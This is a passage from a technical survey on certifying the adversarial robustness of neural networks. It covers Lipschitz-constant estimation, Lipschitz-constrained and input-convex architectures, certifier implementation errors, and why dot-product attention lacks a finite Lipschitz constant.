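The rotation example has only two dimensions, so the ball that encloses the box has a radius √2 times the box's. In d dimensions, the corners of a box with radius r are r√d away from its centre. A box of radius 0.01 in 512 dimensions therefore needs a ball of radius 0.23.

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the factor is about 55. Many papers certify a 2-norm radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. The largest box that fits inside this ball has a radius of 0.65/255, less than one step on the brightness scale. The certificate would need a 2-norm radius of 0.43 to cover the box with ε = 2/255 that researchers often use for IBP training.

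In a partly constrained network, the verifier's bound may loosen in this way more than once. If the verifier has only a box after an unconstrained sublayer, it has to enclose that box in a new ball before the next Lipschitz sublayer. Doing this twice in 512 dimensions can enlarge the radius by a factor of 512 in total. The verifier avoids the repeated loosening if it can carry the original ball through the unconstrained sublayer, but this again requires a finite Lipschitz constant for that sublayer.

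Measuring every constant in the ∞-norm avoids the conversion but loses the advantage over IBP. A linear layer's ∞-norm constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W. For a 45° rotation it is √2, so the constants of ten rotations again multiply to 32.

### Constants that hold only near the input

A proof about a small region can use a local Lipschitz constant, which only has to hold in that region and can be much smaller than one that holds for all inputs.

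Huang and colleagues use interval bounds to find a local Lipschitz bound. If the interval bounds show that a ReLU is inactive throughout the region, the method deletes its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows and columns never increases the spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is at most the original product. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has norm 3, but if the first ReLU stays inactive, the first row is deleted and the norm falls to 1.

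They also trained networks to make more neurons constant. Their modified ReLU stops rising above a learned threshold, so a neuron whose input is provably above the threshold can be removed from the bound as well. This let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. At a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 54.3% with ReLU and 60.7% with another activation, MaxMin. Accuracy on unperturbed images and certified accuracy were both higher than for earlier Lipschitz-based methods, so adding interval bounds, which take little compute, improved the Lipschitz certificate without reducing accuracy.

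Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use linear bounds instead. The constant over a region is the largest norm of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its slopes, anywhere in that region. For a ReLU network the Jacobian is

W_n D_(n−1) W_(n−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every active ReLU and 0 for every inactive one. The method treats the calculation of this product and its norm as a second network and propagates linear bounds through it. If a ReLU is undecided, its entry in D can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Multiplying a slope s by this entry gives a value between min(s, 0) and max(s, 0). These limits are themselves ReLU functions, for which good bounding lines already exist.

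The table gives average ∞-norm constants over small boxes around test images. RecurJac is an earlier method that uses intervals where the new method uses sloping lines. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs.

| Network | Product of layer constants | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three dense layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| MNIST, four-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
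| CIFAR-10, six-layer convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, six-layer convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The estimate is up to several thousand times tighter than the product, but a constant of about one million is still too large for a useful certificate. Even with a margin of 10, it would certify a radius of only 0.000005. A tighter estimate can't make a network robust if neither its training nor its design kept its sensitivity low.

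The bounds on the Jacobian can also prove monotonicity by showing that a slope is never negative. For a network that predicts income from census data, Shi and colleagues proved for 98 of 100 test cases that the score for high income rises with weekly working hours when the person's other features are held fixed.

### Semidefinite programs and their decomposition

A tighter method, LipSDP, considers how changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs depend on one another. A small network shows the idea:

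|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product is 2, while the true constant is 1. Suppose x changes by a, and the two ReLU outputs change by z₁ and z₂. Since a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, an output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more than it. Therefore

z₁(a − z₁) ≥ 0 and z₂(−a − z₂) ≥ 0.

Expanding the terms confirms that

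a² − (z₁ + z₂)² = (a − z₁ + z₂)² + 2z₁(a − z₁) + 2z₂(−a − z₂).

All three terms on the right are non-negative, so the output change z₁ + z₂ is never larger in size than a. This proves that the constant is 1.

LipSDP automates the search for such a proof. It gives each neuron's inequality a non-negative weight, which was 2 for both neurons in this example, and searches for the weights that prove the smallest possible constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix covers the neurons of all layers at once, so the computation needed grows quickly with the size of the network. In tests by Shi and colleagues on small dense networks, LipSDP took 11 seconds with 32 neurons per layer and 103 seconds with 64, and failed to finish within 1,000 seconds with 128.

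ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani introduced in 2024, splits the large program into a sequence of small ones. The large matrix links only neighbouring layers, so one can check its eigenvalues layer by layer. Each stage passes the next a matrix describing an ellipsoid that contains all possible changes in the current layer's output. The ellipsoid can be longer in some directions than in others, whereas the product rule passes on a single radius for every direction. The amount of computation grows only linearly with depth. Because the method chooses the weights for one layer at a time, its bounds were somewhat looser than LipSDP's in the tests.

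The newer ECLipsE-Gen-Local also uses the ellipsoids to calculate intervals. If L_k is the Lipschitz constant from the network's input to neuron k, and the input lies in a ball of radius r, then the neuron's value is within L_k·r of its value at the centre. This interval limits the slope of the neuron's activation function, which tightens the bounds for the next layer. The method of Huang and colleagues works in the opposite direction, using intervals to reduce the constants.

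For the random 30-layer network with a product of 3 × 10¹⁰, the local bounds came close to the gradient norm of 0.0015 once the input ball was small enough. The bound from the most accurate version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from a faster version at 1/125. On some other random networks, the bound was more than a billion times tighter than one from LipSDP. To keep LipSDP feasible there, Xu and Sivaranjani had to split the network into groups of ten layers and multiply the groups' constants, which brings back much of the looseness of the product.

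These factors are so large partly because the random networks were so flat. For a trained MNIST network with three hidden layers and a penalty on its Jacobian, the product was 236, and the local bounds increased the average certified radius over 20 test images by a factor of only 6.14.

A local constant can certify robustness only within the ball for which it was computed, because the constant may be higher outside. If a verifier computes the constant for a ball of radius 0.1 and the margin formula gives 0.3, it has proved robustness only up to 0.1. The verifier can try several balls and keep the largest certified radius. All the tests used ordinary feed-forward networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

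### Building the looseness out of the network

Designers can avoid the need for a better estimate by building a network for which the simple product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is good enough. They usually give every layer a constant of at most 1. The certified radius then depends only on the margin, so training has to make the margin large. One way is to penalize margins below √2·ε, where ε is the desired radius. Brau and colleagues warn that without such a loss function, the certificates remain correct but the certified radii are close to zero.

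The choice of activation affects how much margin the network can achieve. In the network for |x|, both weight matrices must be divided by √2 to bring their norms down to 1. The output is then |x|/2, so the looseness of the product of norms now halves the network's actual margin. MaxMin avoids this loss. It takes pairs of neurons and returns the larger value followed by the smaller one, which never increases the distance between two inputs. Applied to x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x| exactly, with both matrices still at norm 1. This fits the higher certified accuracy that Huang and colleagues obtained with MaxMin.

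A suitable residual connection can solve the same problem for ReLU. Brau and colleagues list a design called CPL, which computes

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The general rule for residual connections bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by 3, but the true constant is at most 1. Wherever the layer's slope exists, it is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀDW, where D again records the active ReLUs. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the slope matrix lie between −1 and 1. With W = −1 and b = 0, the layer computes x + 2ReLU(−x), which is |x|. The layer has the same structure as a transformer's classic feed-forward sublayer with its residual connection, except that the second matrix is a fixed multiple of the transpose of the first.

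Residual networks with Lipschitz constant 1 and ReLU activations can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded set of inputs. It is still unknown whether the same is true for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier.

### Certified accuracy in practice

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues reported in 2021 that their network gave a correct, certified answer for 60.7% of images at radius 0.141. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) cites a 2024 result of 78.1% at the same radius, and gives the accuracy of the most advanced Lipschitz-constrained networks on unperturbed images as roughly 88%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95%, so the constraint lowers accuracy by at least seven percentage points even without a perturbation, and about ten more images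 in every hundred lack a correct, certified answer at that radius.

More training data reduces this loss of accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that adding images from a generative model to the training data has raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five points. At that rate, further gains quickly require very large data sets.

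Researchers have also extended the approach to the much larger ImageNet photo collection. LipNeXt, presented in 2026, scales it to models with billions of parameters. Its layers multiply the image's features by an orthogonal matrix, shift them to neighbouring positions, and multiply by the matrix's transpose, instead of learning convolution kernels. None of these steps changes distances, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

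### From a theorem to a program

The margin certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but a program has to compute the Lipschitz constant and check the margin. Tobler and colleagues found several errors in the program for GloRo, a widely used method for training networks with Lipschitz certificates. One error concerned a tiny number the program added to avoid division by zero. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. An attack within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images the program had certified.

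Another problem is that the standard algorithm for spectral norms, the power method, can underestimate them. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. W stretches no vector by a factor greater than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If the algorithm stops early, the Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius too large.

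Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. The method replaces W by WᵀW, repeats this n times, takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root of the result. For the 512 × 512 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the estimate falls from 22.6 with no iterations to 1.0015 after eleven. The program calculates with exact fractions and accounts for the error whenever it rounds them.

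For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the program took 17 minutes to compute the constants and certified correct answers for 95.40% of test images at radius 0.3. For a CIFAR-10 network, it took 19 hours and certified 35.95% at radius 0.141. The CIFAR-10 result is low mainly because of the network's simple dense architecture, which classified only 57.7% of unperturbed images correctly. The unverified GloRo program certified only 0.22 percentage points more on the same network. Once the constants are computed, checking a prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

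The proof still assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation. A prediction with a margin just above the threshold could therefore change despite its certificate. If rounding never changed any score by more than η, subtracting 4η from the computed margin would cover the errors at both the original and the perturbed input. But someone would first have to prove that bound for every input in the region, and the certifier does not do this.

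## What does a convex sublayer buy?

Convexity makes the exact minimum of a function over a box or ball easy to compute, but computing the exact maximum remains NP-hard. A convex sublayer is therefore useful when the property needs a lower bound on the sublayer's output, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how far an output can rise or fall by the same amount. A classifier with one convex score can use that lower bound to certify one of its two classes.

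### Lower bounds from a tangent

If f is convex, its tangent at any point x lies below it everywhere:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x) · (x′ − x) for all x′.

On a box of radius r around x, the right-hand side is at least f(x) − r‖∇f(x)‖₁, so one forward pass and one backward pass give a sound lower bound. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x) equals 2 for every x between −1 and 1, but IBP gives a range of 0 to 4. The tangent at 0 is the constant 2, so it gives the exact lower bound.

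One tangent may give a loose lower bound, but the highest of several tangents is also a valid lower bound and is at least as tight. The bundle method, which Amos and colleagues adapt for input-convex networks, minimizes the current bound, adds a tangent to f at the minimizer, and repeats. The bound's minimum is below the true minimum of f by at most the gap between it and the lowest value of f found so far. Amos and colleagues minimize the network to make predictions, but a verifier can use the same procedure.

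With ReLU activations, the exact minimum is also the solution of a linear program. The program replaces each layer's equation by two inequalities:

z_(i+1) ≥ 0 and z_(i+1) ≥ W_i z_i + U_i x + b_i.

These inequalities allow a neuron's value to be too high. But all later weights W_i are non-negative, so this cannot lower the output, and the program still finds the true minimum. The inequalities are the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation, so the convex relaxation barrier does not apply to lower bounds on an input-convex network.

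### Upper bounds are NP-hard

Let q₁, …, q_m be the rows of a matrix Q, and consider

f(u) = Σ_i |q_i · u| = Σ_i [ReLU(q_i · u) + ReLU(−q_i · u)].

This one-hidden-layer network is input-convex because all its output weights are 1. Its maximum over the box [−1, 1]^d is ‖Q‖∞→1, the matrix norm that encodes maximum cut, so computing it exactly is NP-hard.

For the graph of three vertices, all connected to each other, f is the sum of the three differences |u_i − u_j|. Its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 4. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 6, and IBP gives 12. Trying every corner would give the exact maximum, but a box in 20 dimensions already has about a million corners.

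Maximizing f over the box is easy, however, if the network is monotone as well as convex, because the maximum is then at the box's upper corner. Monotonicity requires the weights on the input to be non-negative too, which rules out the differences between inputs that make f hard to maximize.

Convexity also makes one kind of Lipschitz constant easier to compute. For a network with one output, the 1-norm constant is the steepest slope with respect to any single input. Froese and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard for ordinary ReLU networks, even with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time for input-convex ones. The slope of a convex function never decreases as one moves in a fixed direction, so the steepest slopes appear far from the origin, where the biases no longer matter. One can therefore find the constant by removing all the biases, running the network twice per input,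 with that input set to 1 and then −1 and the rest set to zero, and taking the largest output.

In the ∞-norm, Froese and colleagues' method needs 2^d linear programs instead of 2d. For the function f above, the ∞-norm constant equals its maximum over the box, so computing the constant is NP-hard too.

### Choosing the convenient direction

Some applications need only the easy direction. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) trains a network to recognize which operating states of a power grid remain feasible if several components fail. The network accepts a state if its output is at most zero, so the accepted states form a convex set. To prove that all of them satisfy a linear limit, a computer can maximize a linear function over this set, which is a convex problem.

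The natural use of a convex sublayer in a classifier is to protect one class. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary email and has no reason to make ordinary email look like spam, so the filter needs certificates only for messages it classifies as spam.

### A Lipschitz part followed by a convex part

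The classifier in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) has two constrained components. A feature map φ with Lipschitz constant L transforms the input x, and an input-convex network g turns the result into one score. The classifier chooses the protected class when this score, g(φ(x)), is positive.

Suppose a perturbation δ changes x. The tangent inequality for g and the Lipschitz bound for φ give

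g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − L‖∇g‖_* ‖δ‖,

where ∇g is the gradient of g at φ(x), and ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. The 2-norm is its own dual, while the 1-norm and the ∞-norm are each other's duals. The score stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < g(φ(x)) / (L‖∇g‖_*).

For a score of 3, a gradient norm of 2 and L = 1.5, the certified radius is 3/(1.5 · 2) = 1.

An ordinary Lipschitz certificate would have to use the steepest slope of g anywhere in the region. If that slope were 10, the radius would be only 0.2. When g is convex, the slope at the input is enough, since the descent can only get less steep as we move in the direction that lowers g.

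The certificate can still be smaller than the true radius. For example, without a feature map, g(x) = x² − 1 has a score of 3 and a slope of 4 at x = 2, so the certified radius is 0.75. The prediction changes at x = 1, so the true radius is 1. Without a feature map, a verifier can find the exact radius by computing the distance from x to the convex set where g is at most zero. This is a convex problem, but it takes more computation than the formula.

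The formula does not work for the other class, because proving that g stays negative requires an upper bound on g, and a tangent gives only a lower bound.

The feature map lets the classifier represent more shapes. Without it, the unprotected class always occupies a convex region. Suppose one class forms a cluster around the origin and the other forms a ring around it. Without the map, the classifier can protect the ring, because a convex region can contain the cluster, but it cannot protect the cluster. With φ(x) = (x, |x|), where the absolute value is taken coordinate by coordinate, it can protect either class. The map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 in the 1-norm, √2 in the 2-norm and 1 in the ∞-norm, so it reduces the certified radius by at most a factor of two for a given score and gradient.

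### Certified radii and accuracy

Pfrommer and colleagues tested four two-class problems: the handwritten digits 3 and 8, shirts and T-shirts, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, and malware files converted to 512 × 512 pixel images. They compared their method with a Lipschitz network built from orthogonal layers, with the complete verifier α,β-CROWN, and with randomized smoothing. Smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an input, and its certificates hold only with high probability. The times are averages per input.

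| Task | Accuracy, feature-convex (%) | Accuracy, orthogonal layers (%) | Time, feature-convex (s) | Time, α,β-CROWN (s) | Time, Gaussian smoothing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 99.0 | 100 | 0.0016 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Malware | 97.9 | – | 0.0030 | 6.1 | 112 |
| Shirts and T-shirts | 83.1 | 87.5 | 0.0018 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Cats and dogs | 68.0 | 76.1 | 0.0018 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

The time for α,β-CROWN is for checking a single radius, on a smaller network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons.

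In the 1-norm, the feature-convex radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks. On malware they were about 100 times larger than those from smoothing. Each pixel in the malware images is one byte, scaled between 0 and 1, so a 1-norm radius of r covers arbitrary changes to up to r bytes. But an attacker can change far more bytes than that just by reordering unrelated instructions, and Pfrommer and colleagues expect little immediate practical effect. The classifier also separated one family of malware from 24 others, rather than malware from harmless programs, because licensing makes harmless programs difficult to distribute as test data.

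The results were less impressive in the other norms. The 2-norm radii were generally slightly smaller than those from Gaussian smoothing. In the ∞-norm, networks designed for that norm did much better on the digits and better on the clothing. The dual norm probably explains why the results varied by norm. A 1-norm certificate divides by the largest slope for any one pixel, which tends to shrink as images get larger, while an ∞-norm certificate divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes, which tends to grow.

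The main weakness is accuracy on harder images. The 68% accuracy on cats and dogs is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the feature map and data augmentation, the network reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images and 57.3% on test images. Yet Pfrommer and colleagues showed that some input-convex network classifies every training image correctly. They tried to reconstruct each cat image as a weighted average of all the dog images, and each dog image from the cat images, but no reconstruction came close. A convex region can therefore contain every training image of one class and none of the other. They conclude that better training could bring large improvements. However, fitting the training images does not guarantee good results on new ones, and random points in enough dimensions are separable in the same way.

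### Two convex scores

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and compare the scores. If two classes' scores are both convex, the margin between them is a difference of convex functions, which need not be convex. Pfrommer and colleagues note that this leaves no tractable certificate. One of their remedies is to make the protected class's score convex and all the others concave, so that each margin is convex. Another is to put a feature-convex classifier in front of an ordinary one. In a further malware test, a feature-convex network first separated malware from simulated harmless files, and an unconstrained ResNet-18 then identified the malware's family. The combination was 96.5% accurate. The certificates covered only the first decision, so an attacker could not make malware pass as harmless with a change inside the certified radius, but might still change the reported family.

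As with monotone networks, allowing differences restores full flexibility. *CDiNN* (2021) proposes networks of this form, and every ReLU network with one hidden layer already has it. One can group the neurons with positive output weights and those with negative output weights:

f(x) = Σ_(i∈P) ReLU(w_i · x) − Σ_(i∈N) ReLU(w_i · x),

after absorbing the sizes of the output weights into the vectors w_i and leaving out biases. Froese and colleagues describe what this means geometrically. ReLU(w · x) is the largest value of y · x for y on the line segment from 0 to w. The first sum is therefore the largest value of y · x over a zonotope Z_P, which contains all sums of points from the segments in P. The second sum does the same for a zonotope Z_N. The output is positive for some x exactly when Z_P has a point outside Z_N. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is hard in general, so knowing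 the two convex parts does not make the sign of their difference easy to determine.

A verifier can still get a sound lower bound by keeping the first convex function and replacing the second with a linear upper bound. For x² − |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, the lowest line above |x| is the constant 1, which gives a lower bound of −1. The true minimum is −¼. If the verifier splits the interval at zero, |x| is linear on each half and both lower bounds are exact. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

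### Convex blocks inside a larger verifier

Salman and colleagues describe the best convex relaxation of a single layer as the region between the greatest convex function below the layer and the smallest concave function above it. If the verifier treats a convex block as one such layer, the lower function is the block itself, so the relaxation loses no precision on that side. On a box, the upper function depends on the block's values at all the corners, and there are too many corners to list when the block is wide.

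Whether the exact lower bound is useful depends on the next layer. In a classic feed-forward sublayer, W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, non-negative entries in W₂ are enough to make every output convex in the sublayer's input. But if a later map multiplies one of these outputs by a negative weight, a lower bound on the result requires an upper bound on that output. Everything after the sublayer must therefore be non-decreasing, and also convex for the whole composition to stay convex. An unconstrained linear map can come before the sublayer, since a convex function of a linear function is convex.

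Forecasting networks that take their own predictions as input need non-negative input weights for the same reason, as *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) notes.

Amos and colleagues describe a partially input-convex network, which is convex in one group of inputs but need not be convex in the rest. If a perturbation affects only the first group, the verifier can fix the other inputs and still find the exact minimum efficiently.

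Convexity is easier to build in than to check afterwards. Froese and colleagues can check a network with one hidden layer in polynomial time by grouping the ReLUs that switch at the same place and testing whether each group bends upwards. For example, 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is convex despite its negative weight, because its slope rises from 1 to 2 at zero. The check becomes hard with two or more hidden layers. A verifier can also bound a non-convex layer with convex functions, as *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) does for softmax.

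### A transformer that is convex in its input

*Convexifying Transformers* (2022) and *Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality* (2022) reformulate transformer training as a convex problem in the parameters. This helps to find good weights, but it does not make the output a convex function of the input, which a tangent certificate requires.

Xu, Zhi and Jiang (2026), in *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control*, do build a transformer that is convex in its input. They replace the dot product of query and key with a sum:

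z_ij = ReLU(q_i + k_j + b).

The network uses z_ij to compute a gate, ReLU(D_A z_ij + b_A), and a value, D_V z_ij, where D_A and D_V are non-negative diagonal matrices. It multiplies the gate and the value entry by entry, then averages the products over all positions j. It uses no softmax or normalization, and all its other weight matrices are also non-negative.

Products usually destroy convexity, but this one preserves it because both factors depend on the same number. If a(z) and v(z) are smooth, their product has the second derivative

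a″v + 2a′v′ + av″.

Both functions are non-negative, non-decreasing and convex, so every term is non-negative. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to ReLU by approximating it with smooth functions. Residual connections and the feed-forward sublayers also preserve convexity. The network receives both X and −X so that its output can fall as well as rise with an input.

The input-convex transformer is designed for controlling heating and cooling in buildings, where convexity makes it easier to find the best sequence of thermostat settings. In two simulated buildings, with an eight-hour planning horizon, Xu and colleagues solved the control problem 5.8 and 5.3 times faster with it than with an input-convex recurrent network, at similar prediction accuracy. Convexity is a severe restriction when the function being modeled is far from convex, and the transformer explained only 23% of the variation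 in the rippled surface −cos(4x² + 4y²).

No published work appears to have used this design for verification. Because the network is convex, one forward and one backward pass would give a lower bound on its output that holds for any perturbation of the input sequence. A tight upper bound would be harder to get. The network is monotone in the doubled input (X, −X), so its value at the upper corner of the doubled box is a sound upper bound, but a loose one, as it is for a monotone sublayer with doubled inputs. Even for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, this bound is 2, while the true maximum is 1. Large inputs make the problem worse, because each attention sublayer multiplies two quantities that both grow with z, so the network has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

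## Why does unconstrained attention break the guarantees?

Unlike the input-convex transformer, standard attention uses softmax and dot products, and it lacks the three properties that make constrained sublayers easy to bound: monotonicity, convexity, and a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It does have a finite constant on a bounded set of inputs, but the known bounds on that constant are large. Recent work traces much of the difficulty to multiplying queries by keys, which can make even a single attention head NP-hard to bound exactly.

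### Attention is neither monotone nor convex

Take one coordinate of the value vectors and write it as v_j for token j. The output in that coordinate is the weighted average y = Σ_j a_j v_j. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂y/∂s_j = a_j (v_j − y).

Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value, because the token gains weight and all others lose some. If that value is below the average, the output falls. The value matrix also has both positive and negative entries, so raising an input coordinate can lower some values even if the attention weights stay the same.

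Making all the weight matrices non-negative would not make attention monotonic. Suppose each token is a single number, all the matrices equal 1, and the two tokens are 2 and 0. The first token's scores are 2 · 2 = 4 and 2 · 0 = 0, and its output is 1.964. Raising the second token to 0.5 raises its score to 1, and the output falls to 1.929. The output falls, even though the second token grew, because the average moves weight to it from the first token, which is still larger.

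Convexity fails even when the query is fixed. With two tokens whose values are 1 and 0, the output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first token's score minus the second's. This curve bends upwards for negative s and downwards for positive s. Its tangent at s = 0 reaches 1.5 at s = 4, where the true output is 0.98, so a tangent is not a valid lower bound. If the query varies too, the score is no longer convex. The product qk equals −1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a convex function could be at most −1 halfway between them, but qk is 0 there.

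Evaluating a monotone feed-forward sublayer at two corners of its input box, or using the tangents of a convex one, therefore helps a verifier only within that sublayer. The verifier needs another method for the next attention sublayer.

### No finite Lipschitz constant

Softmax alone is not very sensitive. Luo and colleagues confirm that its exact Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is ½. But Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention as a whole has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, including the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the ∞-norm.

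The argument is easiest to follow when tokens are single numbers and all weights equal 1. The output for the first token is then

f₁ = Σ_j a_j x_j, with a_j proportional to exp(x₁x_j).

Its derivative in x₁ is

∂f₁/∂x₁ = a₁ + a₁x₁(x₁ − f₁) + Var,

where Var is the variance of the tokens, each counted according to its attention weight. At x₁ = 0 all scores are zero, so each of the n tokens gets the weight 1/n, and the derivative is 1/n + Var. The other tokens can be as far apart as we like, so the variance has no upper limit.

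For the tokens (0, m, −m), the variance is 2m²/3 and the derivative is

1/3 + 2m²/3,

which equals 1 for m = 1, 67 for m = 10 and 6,667 for m = 100. When x₁ = 0, the contributions of m and −m cancel and the output is 0. But for m = 100, moving x₁ to 0.01 changes their scores to 1 and −1, and the output jumps to 57.5.

Limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices is enough to control an ordinary linear layer, but it does not remove the problem for attention. Multiplying the scores by 0.01 lowers the derivative at m = 100 to 67, but the derivative still grows with m². Kim and colleagues prove the general result for any number of dimensions and heads with nonzero weight matrices, and show that adding biases to queries and keys makes no difference.

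Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded region of inputs, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. People often argue that real inputs are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers the restriction to bounded inputs insignificant in practice because the input space is finite. But the constant depends on the size of the region, which in a deep network depends on all the earlier sublayers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), which builds transformers without layer normalization, therefore has to bound the size of the activations at every layer before it can bound the attention.

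### How large the constant is on a bounded region

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bound the constant for texts of n tokens whose vectors have a 2-norm of at most R. With A = W_QW_Kᵀ/√d_k, the bound for one head is

√3 ‖W_V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

It grows like √n with the length of the text and like R² with the size of the tokens. For attention that looks only at earlier tokens, as in most language models, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1.

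Luo and colleagues list two other bounds. The one by Hu and colleagues (2024) covers a ball of radius δ around a text X:

n(n + 1)(‖X‖ + δ)² ‖W_V‖(‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ + 1).

For 100 tokens of norm 10, with every matrix norm set to 1 and a very small δ, this gives about 200 million, while the bound of Castin and colleagues gives about 3,500.

Yudin and colleagues (2025) take the attention weights into account. If P is the matrix of weights and p_i its row for token i, their bound at X is

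‖W_V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ max_i ‖diag(p_i) − p_ip_iᵀ‖).

The last norm measures how easily the attention weights shift. It is ½ when a token divides its attention equally between two others, 1/n when it attends equally to all n, and zero when it attends to only one. In the same example, the bound is at most about 10,000, 201 and 10, respectively. This bound applies to a single input, but a certificate requires the largest value anywhere in the region. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) derives an exact local value that also depends on the attention weights. It measures input changes in the ∞-norm and output changes in the 1-norm, and extends the result to complete layers.

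The growth with √n does occur. Suppose every token attends almost entirely to the same token. Moving that token by ε then moves all n outputs by about ε, a change of about √n·ε in the 2-norm. Castin and colleagues prove that when W_V is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 at some inputs, unless the text is extremely long. With the weights and token sizes of the language models BERT and GPT-2, texts are never that long in practice.

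Castin and colleagues measured the local constant of attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. In two versions of BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, it grew roughly like the fourth root of n on these passages, slower than the predicted √n, which appeared on inputs they designed to be sensitive. In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n on real text, apparently because the size of the tokens was correlated with the length of the text.

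The growth with R² comes from near-ties between attention scores. Castin and colleagues show that if each token has a single highest-scoring match, scaling up all the tokens concentrates the attention weights on those matches, and the constant approaches a value no greater than ‖W_V‖√n, whatever the value of R. Inputs with exact ties have measure zero, but a certificate has to hold at every point in the verifier's region, including any ties.

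### What normalization adds and costs

Normalization bounds the input to attention without any further constraint. Before the learned scaling, both RMSNorm and layer normalization give each token a norm of at most √d. The radius R then depends only on the normalization's parameters, so Kim and colleagues' example with ever larger tokens can't occur inside a normalized transformer. Some verification papers replace normalization with a step that only subtracts the mean, which removes this bound.

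The resulting constant is finite but large. GPT-2's smallest version has d = 768, so R is about 27.7. With 100 tokens and all matrix norms equal to 1, Castin and colleagues' first formula gives about 26,600 for one head. Multiplying this number over twelve blocks gives roughly 10⁵³, even if everything else in the network had a constant of 1. The network's true constant is probably much smaller, but that cannot be shown with the product rule.

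Normalization also magnifies changes to tokens whose entries are nearly equal. Ignoring the learned scaling, the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change is

1/√(σ² + δ),

where σ² is the variance of the token's entries and δ is the small constant in the denominator. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the factor is 1 for σ = 1, about 10 for σ = 0.1 and about 95 for σ = 0.01. At σ = 0 it reaches 316. Without δ it would be unbounded.

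A verifier has to use the smallest variance in its region. If it describes a token by a box and the ranges of all the coordinates overlap, the box contains a vector whose entries are all equal. The smallest variance is then zero, so the verifier has to use the full factor of 316, even if no real token comes close to that vector.

### Softmax is the easy part

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) asks which step of attention makes exact bounds hard to compute. The task is to find the largest value of a linear function of a single head's output, such as the head's contribution to the difference between two words' scores. The weights are fixed, and each token can vary within its own convex set.

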